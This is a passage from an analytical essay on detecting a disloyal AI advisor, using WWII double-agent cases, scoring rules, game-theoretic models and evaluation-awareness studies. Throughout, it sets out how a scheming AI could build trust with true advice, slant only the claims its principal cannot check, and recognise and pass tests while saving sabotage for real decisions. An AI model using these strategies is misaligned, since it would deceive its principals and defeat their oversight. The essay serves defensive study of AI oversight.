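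Newer models still fell short of the employee standard. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch's scores measure the quality of work, not the success of decisions, so nobody can subtract five points of sabotage from them directly. But if leading models can miss about a third of the requirements through ordinary error, a principal has little reason to blame a small shortfall on disloyalty.

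In a pilot experiment on other models during the first round, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A sabotaging advisor could have done the same thing to make a competitor look weak. Hong and colleagues present the low limit as a flaw in the setup, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate.

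The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended tasks that called for judgment, which make up most of a strategic advisor's work. Poor performance makes sabotage harder to distinguish from ordinary error, but models are becoming more reliable at some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Once a model performs a task reliably, an unexplained failure is more suspicious.

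### Scoring forecasts instead of decisions

A principal can collect evidence faster by breaking advice into forecasts that have a date, a probability and a clear result. The energy ministry could require the advisor to state the chance that the supplier will offer a lower price by 31 March, that the supplier will miss a debt payment by June, or that the market price will exceed the contract price on 1 February. Ten forecasts with each monthly decision would produce 120 results a year.

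A common way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If the true probability is p and the advisor states f, the expected score is:

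p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when f equals p. A saboteur's misstatements therefore worsen its record on average, even if it doesn't care about its score.

The score penalizes errors in either direction equally, so it cannot distinguish a careless advisor from a slanted one. Suppose each of 100 forecasts gives the chance that a different supplier will cut its price, and 40 of the suppliers do. In the table, an accurate advisor always forecasts 40%. A careless one forecasts 25% for half the suppliers and 55% for the other half, and 20 suppliers in each half cut their prices. A slanted advisor, steering the ministry toward signing early, forecasts 25% every time.

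| Advisor | Brier score | Average forecast | Price cuts that happened | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2400 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Careless | 0.2625 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Slanted | 0.2625 | 25% | 40% | 15 points too low |

The careless and slanted advisors have identical Brier scores, but only the careless advisor's errors cancel out. With the same error rates as before, the principal would need only about 57 forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 40% from a stated rate of 25%. The principal also no longer has to know how often honest advice succeeds, because the advisor's own probabilities provide the standard. Hard questions are also less of a problem, since an honest advisor answers them with less confidence.

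A cleverer saboteur could make its errors cancel. It might understate the chance of a price cut by 15 points and overstate the chance of a shortage by 15 points. The average error would be zero, although both errors push the minister toward signing. The principal can catch this by giving each forecast a sign, sᵢ, which is +1 if a higher probability favours signing and −1 if it favours waiting:

Lean = (1/N) Σ sᵢ(fᵢ − oᵢ)

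In this example, the lean is 15 points toward signing. The ministry should assign the signs before it sees the results, as Finke and Casper fixed their analysis in advance. It should also limit how many interests it checks, because each extra check can add a false alarm.

An honest advisor's forecasts can also be biased. If its training data came from years when suppliers rarely cut prices, it might underestimate the chance of a price cut in every memo. Varying whose interests are at stake would help distinguish this bias from disloyalty. 57 forecasts are enough only if they are independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on the same winter might provide little more evidence than one.

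### What forecast scores miss

An advisor can also do harm by holding back what it knows. Suppose half the suppliers are in financial trouble and have a 70% chance of cutting prices, while the rest have a 10% chance. An advisor that uses the files well would forecast 70% or 10% for each supplier and have an expected Brier score of 0.15. One that ignores the files and always forecasts 40% would have a worse score, 0.24. Neither advisor's forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the 40% forecast matches the share of suppliers that cut their prices. The second advisor's record looks like that of an honest forecaster with limited skill, unless the principal has a better forecaster for comparison.

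Understating the risk of a rare disaster hardly changes an advisor's expected Brier score. If the supplier has a 5% chance of collapse and the advisor says 1%, the expected score rises only from 0.0475 to 0.0491, about 3%. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened, would rise by about 21%. With either score, though, the principal could learn little until some collapses had happened.

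Many of the most important forecasts can't be checked against an outcome, because they concern what would have happened under a different decision. An advisor could forecast accurately wherever the principal can check and slant only its forecasts about options the principal then rejects. It could also give honest probabilities and still recommend the wrong choice by overweighting price certainty.

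Forecast scores are least useful for options that the advisor never mentions. If the memo leaves out the two-year contract, it contains no forecast about it, and the advisor's record can stay excellent while the minister chooses between two worse deals. The ministry's staff can reduce this risk by listing the options themselves, but they may miss some, and finding those is one reason to consult an advisor.

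## True information given to win trust

A good record of outcomes or forecasts counts in an advisor's favour only if a disloyal advisor would probably have a worse one. A patient saboteur can build an equally good record by giving sound advice until the principal trusts it, and then exploit that trust on a more important decision. British intelligence did this to Germany on a large scale in the Second World War, through agents the Germans believed were their own.

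*Chicken feed* is true information that a deceiver supplies to win trust. If a suspicious principal plants a harmless question, that is a *known-answer test* instead, because the principal chooses the question.

### How MI5 ran German agents

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran the Double-Cross System throughout the Second World War. The main inside account is Masterman (1972), *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the double agents, and he wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945.

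Some of the agents were German spies who cooperated to save their lives after the British caught them on arrival. Others had let the Germans recruit them and then offered to work for Britain. One parachutist could need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper. If the Germans asked him about a factory, he or a stand-in went to look at it, as a real spy would, so that the report contained the right details.

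The first of these agents, Arthur Owens, code-named SNOW, never became trustworthy. He was a Welsh-born electrical engineer who had dealt with both British and German intelligence before the war. *Double Agent Snow* (Parra, 2023) reconstructs his case from MI5's files. The British arrested him in September 1939, and he began sending radio messages to Germany under their control. Early in 1941 he met his German contacts in Lisbon and afterwards claimed they had found him out. But they had also given him £10,000 and sabotage equipment, and MI5 could not establish whether the confrontation had happened. A doctor MI5 consulted called him a "consummate liar", and he spent the rest of the war in jail.

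Much of what SNOW supplied was nevertheless true and useful. He named German intelligence officers and the addresses they used. His radio contacts revealed the frequencies, schedules and message headings of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. According to HistoryNet, this helped British codebreakers identify the Abwehr's other traffic. MI5 benefited from him for eighteen months without determining whose side he was on.

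### What the committee gave away

Every message to Germany needed written approval, which the Twenty Committee organised from January 1941. Its members came from the armed services, the intelligence agencies and the civil authorities. For each true item, they weighed what Germany would gain from it against what the agent might achieve later if the Germans went on trusting him. They also made sure that the agents' reports did not contradict one another badly or look too much alike.

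The committee often left case officers with very little information to pass on. An agent might prepare a full report on the airfield at Northolt, and the Air Ministry would strike out three quarters of it. The case officer then had to write something plausible around the rest. One agent, a Belgian pilot code-named FATHER, received such detailed technical questions that MI5 could find no answers that were both safe and believable, so it had to arrange an overseas posting for him in 1943.

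Masterman describes the information as "mainly true", without giving a share, and argues that the Germans would believe a lie only if it rested on earlier truth. MI5 established many agents without revealing anything especially secret, so the true reports did Britain less harm than one might expect. He came to think that the committee had been too cautious. It had long feared that undiscovered German spies would contradict a false report, but *Double Cross*, Ben Macintyre's history of the system, says that by June 1943 MI5 had concluded that it controlled every German agent in Britain.

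The true reports brought MI5 some benefits early on. New spies often arrived with the name of an established agent to contact in an emergency, and that agent usually worked for MI5. German questions also revealed German plans. In the spring of 1941, for example, the Abwehr began asking less about where Britain stored its food and more about rations and prices. MI5 inferred that Germany was relying less on a quick victory and more on blockade. But the officers in charge always hoped to use the agents for one great deception, and they expected it to expose all of them.

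### GARBO

Their best agent for this purpose was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard. The British turned him down in January 1941, so he offered himself to the Germans, intending to deceive them. They sent him to England, but he went to Lisbon instead. For nine months he made up reports about Britain with the help of a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable. He could not convert pence into shillings, and he told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. They believed him without checking his reports, because he told them what they expected to hear and some of his guesses came close to the truth.

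In 1942, decoded messages showed German forces preparing to attack a convoy to Malta that existed only in one of Pujol's reports. The British brought him to England that April and gave him the code name GARBO. He and his case officer invented a network of sub-agents. By August 1944 the Germans had received about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long radio messages from the network and had paid Pujol about £20,000.

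GARBO's reputation for accurate reporting created a problem whenever one of his imaginary sub-agents was placed to see a real secret. The sub-agent in Liverpool would have noticed preparations for the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, so GARBO reported that the man had fallen ill and later that he had died. MI5 placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

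Early on 6 June 1944, GARBO radioed the Germans that the invasion of France was imminent. The warning was true, but the British had timed it to arrive just too late to help the defenders, as HistoryNet explains. The British gave away almost nothing, and the Germans thought even more highly of GARBO afterwards.

He used that standing three days later, in a long message on 9 June. He reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the landings, when the true number was about 50. The army group in south-east England was partly fictitious, and he pointed out that none of its units had taken part. He concluded that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England.

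Immediately afterwards, German commanders moved two armoured divisions toward the Pas de Calais and recalled an infantry division that had orders to move, presumably to Normandy. Seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais for two weeks. On 11 June, Berlin told its Madrid station that GARBO's reports from the past week had been "confirmed without exception".

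It is uncertain how much of this was due to GARBO, because dummy landing craft and false radio traffic supported the same story, and *Double Cross* quotes Hitler as already expecting the decisive battle at Calais. Masterman thought it pointless to divide the credit.

### What the Germans could and could not check

The Germans could compare their agents' reports with aerial photographs, newspapers and prisoners' statements. MI5 prepared for such checks and faked an act of sabotage for another double agent, Eddie Chapman. After the landings, the Germans took prisoners from units that the agents had correctly listed beforehand. This made them trust the rest of the list, which named divisions supposedly still in England. They had no prisoners from those divisions, some of which did not exist.

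Checking a few claims to judge the rest works only if the checked claims are representative. The British made sure they weren't by telling the truth about units that would soon be in France, where the Germans would meet them anyway, and lying about forces the Germans had no way to see. An AI advisor writing a memo on a gas contract could likewise get every price right, because the ministry can check those, and lie about something the ministry can't check, such as whether the supplier would refuse a better offer in spring.

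British codebreaking made the deception much safer. Over three and a half years, codebreakers read about 140,000 messages in the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher. The messages showed how German officers rated each agent and whether Berlin believed a particular story, so the British could choose which agents to use for the invasion. Few deceivers know so much about the people they deceive, but an AI advisor that reads its principal's email might also see whether the staff had begun to doubt it.

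Even false reports seldom made the Germans distrust a British double agent. The British used agents several times to suggest that an invasion of Norway was coming, and each time they expected to lose the agent when no invasion came. The Germans decided that the Allies had changed their plans or that the agent had been fooled. MI5 once tried to expose one of its own agents through blatant mistakes, so that the Germans would think British double agents were easy to recognise, but the Germans continued to trust him.

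A deceiver takes a risk, however. If the Germans had realised that GARBO was under British control, his insistence on the Pas de Calais would have pointed them to Normandy. A principal who discovers sabotage can similarly learn from the direction of the bad advice.

### When an enemy tells the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this kind of patience mathematically. A receiver must decide whether to trust a source who may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The source reports over several rounds, some more important than others. Because the receiver can judge the source only by past reports, an enemy can become credible by providing accurate and valuable information. The enemy tells the truth until a round is important enough to justify losing the receiver's trust, and then deceives the receiver.

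A simplified version with two rounds shows why. In each round the principal chooses between two options, and only the advisor knows which is right. The stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. The principal gains the stake by choosing correctly and loses it by choosing wrongly, and an enemy gains whatever the principal loses. After each round the principal finds out whether the advice was right. If the advice in the first round was wrong, the principal stops trusting the advisor and guesses in the second, breaking even on average in that round.

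Suppose the principal thinks there is a 20% chance that the advisor is an enemy, and therefore follows its advice at first. The enemy can choose among these plans:

| Enemy's plan | Gain in round one | Gain in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead at once | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Tell the truth, then mislead | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Tell the truth twice | −1 | −10 | −11 |

The enemy does best by telling the truth first. A friend tells the truth too, so the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a true report is from an enemy and from a friend, is:

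P(true report | enemy) / P(true report | friend) = 1 / 1 = 1

As in Wald's sequential test, the principal multiplies the odds that the advisor is an enemy by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Here the ratio is 1, because an enemy trying to win trust is as likely as an honest advisor to give true information in the first round. A clean first round therefore leaves the chance that the advisor is an enemy at 20%.

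The principal would still be right to follow the advice in round two. On average, this yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while guessing yields 0. But if the advisor is an enemy, the principal will lose 10 without having seen any warning in the first round.

If the order is reversed, so that the stake of 10 comes first, an enemy gains 10 by misleading at once. If it told the truth, it would lose 10 to gain 1 later. It therefore misleads immediately, and a true report in the first round proves that the advisor is a friend. When the final stake is 10, the enemy misleads in the first round if the first stake is above 5. Below 5, it tells the truth, because it loses less by doing so than it gains from being trusted later.

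A clean record is also stronger evidence that the advisor is not an enemy when the principal is suspicious from the start. Suppose the chance that the advisor is an enemy is 60%. If enemies always told the truth in round one, the principal would still think the advisor was probably an enemy and would ignore the advice in round two, so an enemy would gain nothing by telling the truth. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, an enemy tells the truth two thirds of the time in round one. A true report then lowers the chance of an enemy from 60% to 50%, and the principal follows the advice in round two only one time in five.

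The model assumes that one lie destroys all trust. The Germans were more forgiving, which reduces what a liar loses by lying early. If the principal in the example excused the first wrong answer as bad luck, the enemy could mislead the principal twice and gain 11.

### Which successes count as evidence

Sound advice is evidence of loyalty only if a saboteur might have given bad advice on the same question. Suppose the energy ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that its advisor is disloyal. The advisor writes 200 sound memos on office leases, but the chance stays at 20% because a saboteur would have written them just as well. Then the ministry asks about a gas contract on which a saboteur would mislead it half the time. If that advice turns out to be sound, the chance falls to about 11%.

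The ministry usually can't be sure that advice was sound and sees only how the decision turned out. If honest advice succeeds 60% of the time and sabotaged advice 55%, a single success lowers the chance of disloyalty from 20% only to about 18.6%. The principal therefore needs many outcomes to judge an advisor, but it has fewer to use because it has to leave out every decision on which a saboteur would have behaved well.

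The principal must also judge the stakes from the saboteur's side. A gas contract may be the ministry's largest decision of the year, but an advisor that secretly favours a shipbuilder would have no reason to spoil it. Its honest memo on gas would then be no better evidence of its loyalty than a memo on leases, while its advice on a minor question about port fees might be revealing. The ministry therefore has to list the parties that could plausibly have corrupted the advisor and ask which decisions each would care about, though the list will omit any party that nobody thought of.

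Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied the same choice from the deceiver's side, asking when a government should risk a double agent or any other means of surprise that may be lost once used. In his model, the best policy is to wait until the stake passes a threshold and then act. He illustrates this with a die game in which the player pays to keep waiting for a good roll. On average, a player wins $7 by accepting the first roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, but loses $3 by holding out for a six.

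Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A principal who has long received good advice from an AI could easily make that mistake.

### Limits on the saboteur's patience

A saboteur that waits may lose its chance to mislead the principal. In the two-round example, an advisor that might be replaced before the large decision does better to do so at once if it sees less than a 20% chance of still being in place. MI5 nearly waited too long. In May 1944 the Germans seized an Abwehr officer who knew that one of its best agents, TRICYCLE, worked for the British. MI5 had to stop using TRICYCLE and the agents linked to him a month before the invasion.

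Deceivers can be impatient for other reasons too. Masterman thought the navy would have used up its double agents too soon, because any naval officer would have sacrificed one to save a ship. An advisor might similarly reveal a planted loyalty early if several people with different aims had planted it. But an advisor with a planted loyalty need not plan anything. If someone had trained it to favour a supplier only in contracts above a certain size, its record on smaller contracts would be clean even if it remembered nothing from one day to the next.

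Ignorance can also give a saboteur away. Pujol's mistakes in Lisbon would have exposed him to any reader who knew Britain. An advisor could likewise mistake a trivial question for an important one, or mislead the principal on a point the staff can easily check. Advisors that know more about the principal's business will make fewer such errors.

Supplying true information can harm the deceiver's own side. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes the case of Juan Frutos, a German agent in the French port of Cherbourg. American counterintelligence officers arrested him in July 1944 and ran him under the code name DRAGOMAN. A committee released so little true material, or "foodstuff", for his reports that he filled them with evasions and explanations. He struggled to explain why he could not describe troops who were moving through the harbour in plain sight. The Germans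 could have asked why he left this out, but they praised his work and sent him more detailed questions.

A principal can look for an advisor that is precise on most subjects but vague on one it should know well, which is a possible sign of sabotage. Telling the truth hurts a saboteur only on subjects where it would harm the interest it serves, so candour on other subjects is little evidence of loyalty. For example, an advisor secretly working for a supplier would have a strong reason not to give an accurate early warning that the supplier is nearly bankrupt.

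Valuable true advice also benefits the principal, whatever the advisor's intentions. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give an example in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more capable one is worth 1 when he behaves well and nothing when he behaves badly, and the board thinks there is only a one in three chance that he is well-intentioned. For a single term, the board should choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it does better to hire the capable one at first, because even a badly intentioned candidate behaves well for the first three terms to protect his reputation. He has an even chance of behaving well in the fourth term and behaves badly in the fifth.

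The board's estimate of his intentions does not improve during the first three terms, but it can still expect a total of about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. The total is higher because every term matters equally and the board can dismiss him after the first bad one. In the two-round example, the principal would gain 1 from an enemy's honesty and then lose 10, which is one reason to limit how much depends on any single piece of advice.

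The Germans had neither protection. The committee chose true information that would help them as little as possible, and their trusted agent misled them on one of the most important decisions of the war.

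## Tests whose answers the principal already knows

A principal can choose questions to which it already knows the answers, instead of judging whatever true information an advisor offers. It can then spot a wrong answer at once, without waiting years for outcomes. But a saboteur that recognises the test can pass it, and some results can be faked.

### How case officers used the test

A case officer asks the agent about something the service can verify without him, such as the name of a spy it has already identified, or sets him a task whose result it can verify. The officer compares the result with what the service knows, then repeats the test on other topics, because one right answer may be luck. Begoum thought one or two meetings usually gave an officer enough material to start checking, and urged speed because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man". He also warned officers not to reveal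 to a double agent what their service knew. An agent who learns that can lie safely about everything else.

MI5 ran such a test in June 1944 on Eddie Chapman, a British safe-breaker whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur. He worked for MI5 under the code name ZIGZAG and had just come back from fifteen months with German intelligence. MI5 already knew about two German spies, Juliusson and Bjornsson, and his interrogator, Robin Stephens, wanted to see whether Chapman would bring them up himself. He did, according to the interrogation report in an online transcription of MI5's files (*Edward Arnold Chapman*, 2021). Stephens took this as good evidence of honesty, but he saw that a man who suspected a trap "might well sacrifice these two unimportant spies to create confidence". Another report from the same detention centre described Chapman's loyalties as finely balanced between England and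 Germany.

Chapman had used the method himself. In Oslo he told his Norwegian girlfriend, Dagmar Lahlum, that he worked for the British. According to *Chapman-Zigzag-2* (2021), he then tested her by asking her to get the address of the local German intelligence office, which he already knew, from his German case officer. She got it. But if she had been working for the Germans, they would have lost nothing by letting her pass the test.

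Both tests were weak because a disloyal person could have given the right answer without losing much. According to Begoum, the Soviet services gave up valuable information to make an important double agent credible. A right answer is therefore strong evidence of loyalty only when a disloyal agent would lose more by giving it than they would gain by being trusted.

### How MI5 faked a successful sabotage

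The Germans had tested Chapman with a task that seemed to meet this standard, because a British double agent was unlikely to blow up a British aircraft factory. They parachuted him into Cambridgeshire on 16 December 1942 with orders to attack the de Havilland factory at Hatfield, which made the Mosquito bomber. But Chapman went straight to the police, and MI5 decided to fake the attack.

MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how, on the night of 29–30 January 1943, a team set out wood and papier-mâché replicas of wrecked transformers and scattered rubble around the power plant. They covered buildings with tarpaulins and painted iron sheets so that the walls and roofs looked half demolished from the air. The scene fooled even the factory's staff, and Chapman radioed the Germans that he had succeeded.

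The transcribed files show that MI5 prepared for each check the Germans might make. It asked for the tracks of any German reconnaissance aircraft that approached the factory. The *Daily Express* printed a short notice about a factory explosion near London, but only in the early edition that went to Lisbon, where the Germans could get it.

In February a British interrogator cross-examined Chapman as the Germans might. He told Chapman that a German observer had been at the factory that night, and Chapman stuck to his story. The rehearsal also exposed a mistake. Chapman had reported the next day that there were two explosions, but if he had driven straight home after setting the charges, he could not have known that both had gone off. MI5 changed the story so that he had stopped his car two miles away and listened.

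The fake still had a flaw. The charge had supposedly gone off underneath the transformers, but when MI5 sent photographs to British explosives experts, they were puzzled that the base of one transformer looked undamaged. A German expert with a good photograph could have noticed the same thing, though MI5's account mentions no German photograph of the site.

The Germans relied heavily on questioning Chapman. In Paris an army officer asked him about fifty technical questions. He could answer none of them, and explained that he had gone to England for sabotage. At a meeting in Berlin, by Chapman's account, one of the three officials was drunk from the start. The Germans credited him with 100,000 reichsmarks for his work in England and 10,000 more for sabotaging a ship in Lisbon, although he had handed the bombs to the ship's captain. They also gave him the Iron Cross. In June 1944, according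 to The National Archives' *Aerial photo of the de Havilland aircraft factory showing faked sabotage*, they sent him back to Britain to spy on military targets and report on the damage done by their V-bombs, so they now depended on him for the kind of report he had already faked.

In the German test, a loyal saboteur would have produced much the same evidence as a double agent who faked the explosion with MI5's help. The British controlled the factory site, the newspaper notice and Chapman himself, so it meant little that all three agreed. The German case officer who judged the result also had a personal reason to believe in Chapman. An officer at the British detention centre observed that Chapman had "made" the case officer's career.

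An AI advisor could fake a test result if it helps produce the evidence used to grade the test. Suppose the energy ministry checks the advisor's price forecasts against a market summary that the advisor also wrote. The two will agree whether or not the forecasts are honest. The ministry should grade the test with evidence the advisor cannot alter, and should not leave the grading to the officials who chose the advisor.

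### Building tests for an AI advisor

The ministry can build tests from its own past decisions. Staff collect only the documents that existed on the day of a decision and change the names, dates and places consistently. A panel then works out what a good advisor could have concluded from those documents. The panel should not treat the outcome as the answer, because a sensible decision may have turned out badly.

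Famous cases are a poor choice because the advisor's training data may include news reports, official inquiries and memoirs about them. Moving a well-known gas dispute to an imaginary copper mine may not hide it, because the sequence of offers and threats stays the same. A loyal advisor could then pass by remembering the answer, while a saboteur could recognise the test and give good advice to pass it. Staff can ask another model to identify the original case and discard any that it names, but the advisor may still recognise cases that the other model misses. Unpublished cases are safer, as are decisions made after the advisor's training ended.

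Staff can also invent a crisis and decide on the best answer before they write the files. They might create a supplier that must repay a large loan in March, and place the evidence in a bank letter, an auditor's note and a series of late payments. The right advice is to wait. A grader who does not know which advisor wrote the memo checks it against a fixed list:

- Did it find the supplier's shortage of cash?
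- Did it present the shortage as a main point or leave it in an annex?
- Did it include waiting among the options, and recommend it?
- Did the warning come before the negotiations?

The ministry should give the same files to human specialists and to other advisors. If most of them also miss a clue, the advisor's failure to spot it is weak evidence of disloyalty. An advisor may also notice that a case is invented if it is too tidy, since real files rarely contain three documents that all point to one answer.

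The most realistic test uses a real, pending question that experts have already answered. The experts write down their answer and keep it off every system the advisor can read. Then the minister's office asks the advisor in the usual way. The advisor has nothing artificial to notice, because the files, the people and the deadline are real. But experts are expensive, so a ministry can run only a few such tests, and the experts may be wrong. If the advisor disagrees with them, a second group should judge both answers without knowing who wrote which.

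As with ordinary successes, passing any of these tests is evidence of loyalty only if a saboteur would have had a reason to fail it.

### When tests and real decisions look alike

In Sobel's model the enemy can wait for the important round because it knows which round that is. A principal can take away this advantage by hiding which cases are real.

The Germans may have tried this on Chapman. He told the British police that the Germans had once flown him out, apparently on his mission, and dropped him by parachute near Nantes in France. They said it was an accident, but he thought it was a test of his reliability and believed he had passed. A case officer can hardly repeat that test on the same man, but a ministry can restart a model from the same state for every case, so that it has no memory of earlier tests.

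Suppose the ministry mixes one real decision with 19 tests that look just like it. If a saboteur picks one of the 20 at random and gives bad advice only there, it has a 5% chance of hitting the real decision and a 95% chance of failing a test. A saboteur that remembers nothing between cases cannot arrange to give bad advice exactly once, so it can only give good advice with the same probability p each time. Its chance of passing all 19 tests and sabotaging the real decision is p¹⁹(1 − p), which is at most 1.9%, when p is 95%.

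Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analysed this situation as a game. "Imperfect recall" means that the advisor cannot tell whether it has faced the task before. The principal runs N tests and uses the advisor only if it gives good advice in all of them. A loyal advisor always does. A saboteur gains R by sabotaging the real decision, loses 1 if it gives good advice there, and gets nothing if the principal never uses it. Its expected gain is:

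p^N × [R(1 − p) − p]

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is its average gain from the real decision. The gain is largest when:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The table shows the saboteur's best choice when R is 19, so that sabotage is worth 19 times what good advice would cost it.

| Number of tests | Good advice in each case | Passes every test | Passes and then sabotages |
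|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 85.5% | 24.4% | 3.5% |
| 19 | 90.3% | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 99 | 94.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Adding tests makes the saboteur behave better in each one, because any given case is less likely to be real. But it also gives the saboteur more chances to fail, and Chen and colleagues prove that the overall chance of catching it always rises. The tests also improve the advice on the real decision. A saboteur that passes 19 tests still gives good advice on that decision about 90% of the time, because it cannot distinguish it from a test.

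A principal may benefit from an advisor it knows is disloyal. If good advice helps the ministry as much as bad advice hurts it, the ministry gains from any advisor that is right more than half the time. The saboteur in the table would give good advice up to 95% of the time in return for a chance to do harm. With very many tests, the ministry could set the pass mark just below 95%, and the saboteur would behave just well enough to meet it. This works only if the ministry commits to rejecting an advisor that scores 80%, even though using that advisor would still do more good than harm. Without that commitment, the tests can still screen out saboteurs, but the ministry can do no better than if it used only loyal advisors.

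If the advisor remembers earlier cases, the principal can try to keep it uncertain about which cases are tests by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The saboteur's best plan is then to give bad advice on the first case, which is a real decision only 1% of the time. But the principal must stick to the number drawn, even if it is zero and the principal strongly suspects the advisor.

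A ministry that can change its mind loses the benefit of testing. If 99 tests have passed, a saboteur with a memory knows that the next case is real and sabotages it. A suspicious ministry foresees this and refuses to use the advisor there. The case before it then becomes the last one that could be real, and the same reasoning rules it out too. Chen and colleagues prove that unless the principal can commit or the advisor has imperfect recall, the principal does no better with tests than by relying on its initial suspicion alone.

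### When the advisor can partly tell them apart

In practice, an advisor may notice clues about which cases are real. Suppose it always recognises a real decision but mistakes each test for reality with probability 0.1, and gives bad advice whenever a case looks real. Its chance of passing all 19 tests is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. It then sabotages the real decision. The result depends heavily on how good the disguise is:

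| Chance of mistaking a test for reality | Passes all 19 tests | Tests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 37.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 82.6% | 299 |

These figures assume that the advisor's mistakes are independent. If the same official wrote all the invented cases, the advisor could recognize every one from a single habit of style, and 299 tests would then be little better than one.

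Chen and colleagues show that tests can still work when the advisor sees such clues. With enough tests, the principal will catch almost every saboteur if each clue the advisor might see in a real decision also appears in tests at some minimum rate. If one clue appears only in real decisions, a saboteur can pass any number of tests while waiting for it. A document with a genuine digital signature could be such a clue if the tests never contain one.

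The model also assumes that only a saboteur ever fails, but loyal advisors make mistakes in strategic advice too. A loyal advisor that gets 5% of the cases wrong has only a 38% chance of passing all 19. The ministry could raise that to 93% by allowing two failures. But a saboteur that makes honest mistakes at the same rate and also sabotages its advice in 10% of the tests would then pass 47% of the time, compared with 5% if no failures were allowed.

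Chen and colleagues require that the principal can simulate the task convincingly and judge the answer reliably, and that the advisor's choice has real consequences only outside the test. They suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the hardest to judge. They also point out that some people may consider it unethical to run a model repeatedly with altered memories if such systems turn out to have welfare.

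### How often models suspect a test

How well a disguise works is an empirical question. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use unless the tester allows for the model's understanding of its situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried to measure models' evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

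Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Its task was to monitor or change the behaviour of another model, or of itself, for example by making that model less inclined to resist being replaced. Every scenario offered ways to do the work badly without being noticed. A second AI model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions, such as the contents of files. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

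To check the realism, they had the simulator re-create everyday tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code. They then showed a model one real record and one simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot. The models' explanations often mentioned the unusually sensitive situation and unusually high stakes, so realistic tools and files were not enough to hide the test.

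The researchers also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These rates do not measure how often the models believed they were being tested. A model sometimes mentioned a test but later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. A model could also suspect a test without saying so, and only its internal activity might reveal that. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

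Souly and colleagues found no clear sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a sample and judged every case in it a false alarm. Most often, the model had made a poor choice and justified it reasonably, though the researchers could not completely rule out sabotage in these cases. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks openly instead of sabotaging them.

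The result is only modest evidence that an advisor is safe. A model might sabotage only when it is confident of escaping detection, or when it meets a trigger that no scenario contained. The study covered sabotage of safety research and did not test whether models would distort decisions. The models tested are also at least about a year old, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

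However, high stakes don't necessarily reveal a test if the advisor's real work also involves high stakes. Souly and colleagues point out that an advisor's suspicion that it is being tested undermines a test less when real tasks raise that suspicion just as often. A ministry can therefore make its real decisions look like tests. It could send every question in the same format, with invented names and altered dates, so that the advisor never sees an undisguised case. It would also have to prevent the advisor from seeing old test files and emails about the grading.

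Disguising the supplier's name prevents the advisor from using what it has learned about that company. Tests without the name might also miss behaviour that depends on it, such as a trained bias towards a particular supplier. But that bias would not affect the advice on the real decision either if the name were disguised there too, unless the advisor recognised the supplier from other details.

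## Checking advice against other sources

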